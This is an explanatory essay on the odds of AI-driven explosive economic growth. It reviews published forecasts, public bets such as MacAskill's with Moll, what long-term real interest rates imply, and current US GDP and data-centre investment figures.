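Few people have published a probability for growth far above 10 percent. In spring 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection* whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or roughly 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. If AI became able to do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. Besiroglu also put the chance of developing such AI this century at about 80 percent, which implies at least a 52 percent chance of explosive growth.

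Besiroglu and Clancy agreed that explosive growth would require automation to speed up greatly or become complete. Besiroglu expected it to speed up because investors can buy more computing power much faster than engineers can redesign factories. He thought the need for human work would prevent explosive growth only if AI remained unable to do about a quarter of all tasks. Clancy replied that machines have been taking over tasks and freeing people to do the remaining ones for more than a century, without any increase in the US growth rate.

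In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the sceptic from that debate says people are still repeating the same arguments. The article describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Organisers rewarded them for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the median superforecaster's estimate had fallen from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's was still 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

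| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Ten times normal growth for a decade, if AI can do most or all human tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, 2023 | The same | 10–20% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth by 2100, if AI can broadly replace workers | about 50% |
| AI experts, 2022 | World growth above 15% in any one year before 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.5% |

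The Asterisk article concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people stay close to their initial beliefs. If so, these probabilities mostly reflect how unusual each person considers the past two centuries of growth, and averaging them would not give a reliable estimate.

### What people have bet

According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the bet between MacAskill, Moll and three others consists of three separate bets, all at odds of four to one.

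| Wins if growth reaches 15% | Stake | Wins otherwise | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins as soon as official figures show the required 15 percent rise in US real GDP per person, so the bet could end well before the 2033 deadline. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the two sides wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions do not change the result. The winners receive inflation-adjusted payments, except that Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

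The bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent, so presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Someone betting on fast growth purely for money would want better odds, because a dollar would be worth less to them in a country that had suddenly become much richer. Of the three Anthropic scenarios, only the extreme one, with growth of 16.6 percent in 2030, would be fast enough to win.

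More people may have joined the bet since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, and listed Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's.

An older bet covers the whole world and allows more time. As the economist Bryan Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that by January 2043, either world output or world energy consumption would exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year. Caplan was willing to bet against Barnett too, though he hopes to lose. Because the bet includes energy, Barnett could win even if official statistics failed to record a boom in output.

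### What interest rates imply

Bond prices reflect the views of people with far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Firms that expect huge returns on machines would borrow more, which would raise rates further.

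Economists often express the effect of growth on saving as

real interest rate = δ + θ × growth in consumption per person

δ measures how impatient people are. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. If δ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of about 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies a rate of between 10 and 11 percent.

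The yield on a 30-year bond combines investors' expectations for each of the next 30 years. The table below is an illustrative calculation with the same values of δ and θ. It assumes that consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, and that investors see some chance of a boom in the following twenty.

| Chance of a boom | 30-year real rate if boom growth is 10% | If it is 30% | If it is 100% |
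|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 19% | 48% |

Interest rates would rise unmistakably if investors were certain of a boom, but a 20 percent chance of one would raise them by less than a percentage point. The effect would be about the same whether the boom brought growth of 10 or 100 percent. Investors would have little need for a bond's payments if they became rich, so they value the bond mainly for what it would pay if no boom happened.

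At the end of 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of roughly 2.5 percent. That was about a percentage point more than when Chow and colleagues published their essay, but government borrowing and central bank policy could explain the rise without AI. A rate this low is good evidence that investors did not consider 10 percent growth from the mid-2030s close to certain, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a one in five chance.

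There are also reasons to doubt that bond prices would reveal even a strong expectation of growth:

- **Unequal gains.** If people expect AI to take their jobs while a few owners get rich, they may save more, which would push rates down.
- **Slow profits.** An investor who expects a boom in 2036 can bet against long-term bonds now, but may lose money for years before other investors agree.
- **Limited evidence.** Data on real rates go back only a few decades, and growth in the countries that have such data never came close to 10 percent.

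Stock prices seem to reflect more optimism. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). But high stock prices don't necessarily imply rapid GDP growth, because shareholders in a few companies can earn enormous profits while GDP grows by 3 percent.

### What the economy is doing now

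Economic growth is still close to its usual rate. Karger and colleagues report that US real GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in the five years to 2025, while labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent and total factor productivity by about 1 percent. World output grew by 3.2 percent in 2024.

Growth does not seem to have changed much in 2026. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026) describes a September discussion between the economist Jason Furman and Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory. Total factor productivity had not risen noticeably, and unemployment was low, at 4.1 percent. McCrory said productivity can stagnate or even fall before it rises, because firms must first spend money reorganising their data and their work.

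Official forecasters expect growth to continue at about its recent pace. The median Federal Reserve projection for US growth in 2027 is 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026), while Musk thinks AI could raise growth that year to 4 percent. The US Congressional Budget Office expects 1.7 percent a year in the long run. The economist Gad Levanon forecasts 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

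AI's main contribution to growth so far has come from building data centres. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related investment added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. If the economy grew at its recent average of 2.4 percent, that would be more than half of all growth. But GDP excludes imports, and many of the chips and servers come from abroad. If imports made up half of the spending, the investment would have added only about 0.7 points.

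Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Econbrowser reports that the largest data centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, an increase of about 1.6 percent of US GDP. If they then held spending at that level, their direct contribution to growth would fall to zero. If they cut back, growth would slow further. Macroeconomists in a survey Econbrowser describes considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession, though most did not expect a recession soon. For data centres alone to raise US growth from 2.4 to 10 percent, even ignoring imports, spending would have to rise by a further $2.4 trillion in the first year.

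The contribution from using AI is harder to measure and appears to be small, since most firms report no effect on productivity. It could grow considerably even without better models. McCrory used data on how long tasks take people with and without AI to estimate that present models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth as their use spreads over the next decade. Growth of about 3.7 percent a year would result, which would be exceptional for the United States and close to the 4 to 5 percent GDP growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, but well below 10 percent. Better models would raise the estimate, but it may be too high for present models because people who already use AI may be those whose work benefits most from it.

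### Whether forecasters will underestimate growth too

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

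This makes the economists' 39 percent chance of slow AI progress look too high. But lowering it would change their growth forecasts little. Even if rapid progress were certain, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3 percent. To conclude that growth will reach 10 percent, we would also have to think these forecasters are wrong about what such AI would do to the economy, which Todd's results don't test.

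GDP figures so far give little reason to think AI could sustain annual growth of 10 percent or more. US growth stayed close to the 2 to 2.5 percent that economists usually forecast, even while AI was exceeding most predictions. This is only weak evidence against a later boom, because delays in adopting AI would produce the same pattern just before growth sped up.

Revenue is a better guide than benchmark scores because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. Faster revenue growth than expected suggests that forecasters underestimated adoption as well as capabilities. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad, so even a large forecasting error at this scale would make little difference to estimates of national growth. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, and the increase in the final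 year would equal more than 5 percent of today's US GDP. GDP could rise by less than that because some of the money would replace spending on other products, or by more if AI were worth much more to customers than they paid for it.
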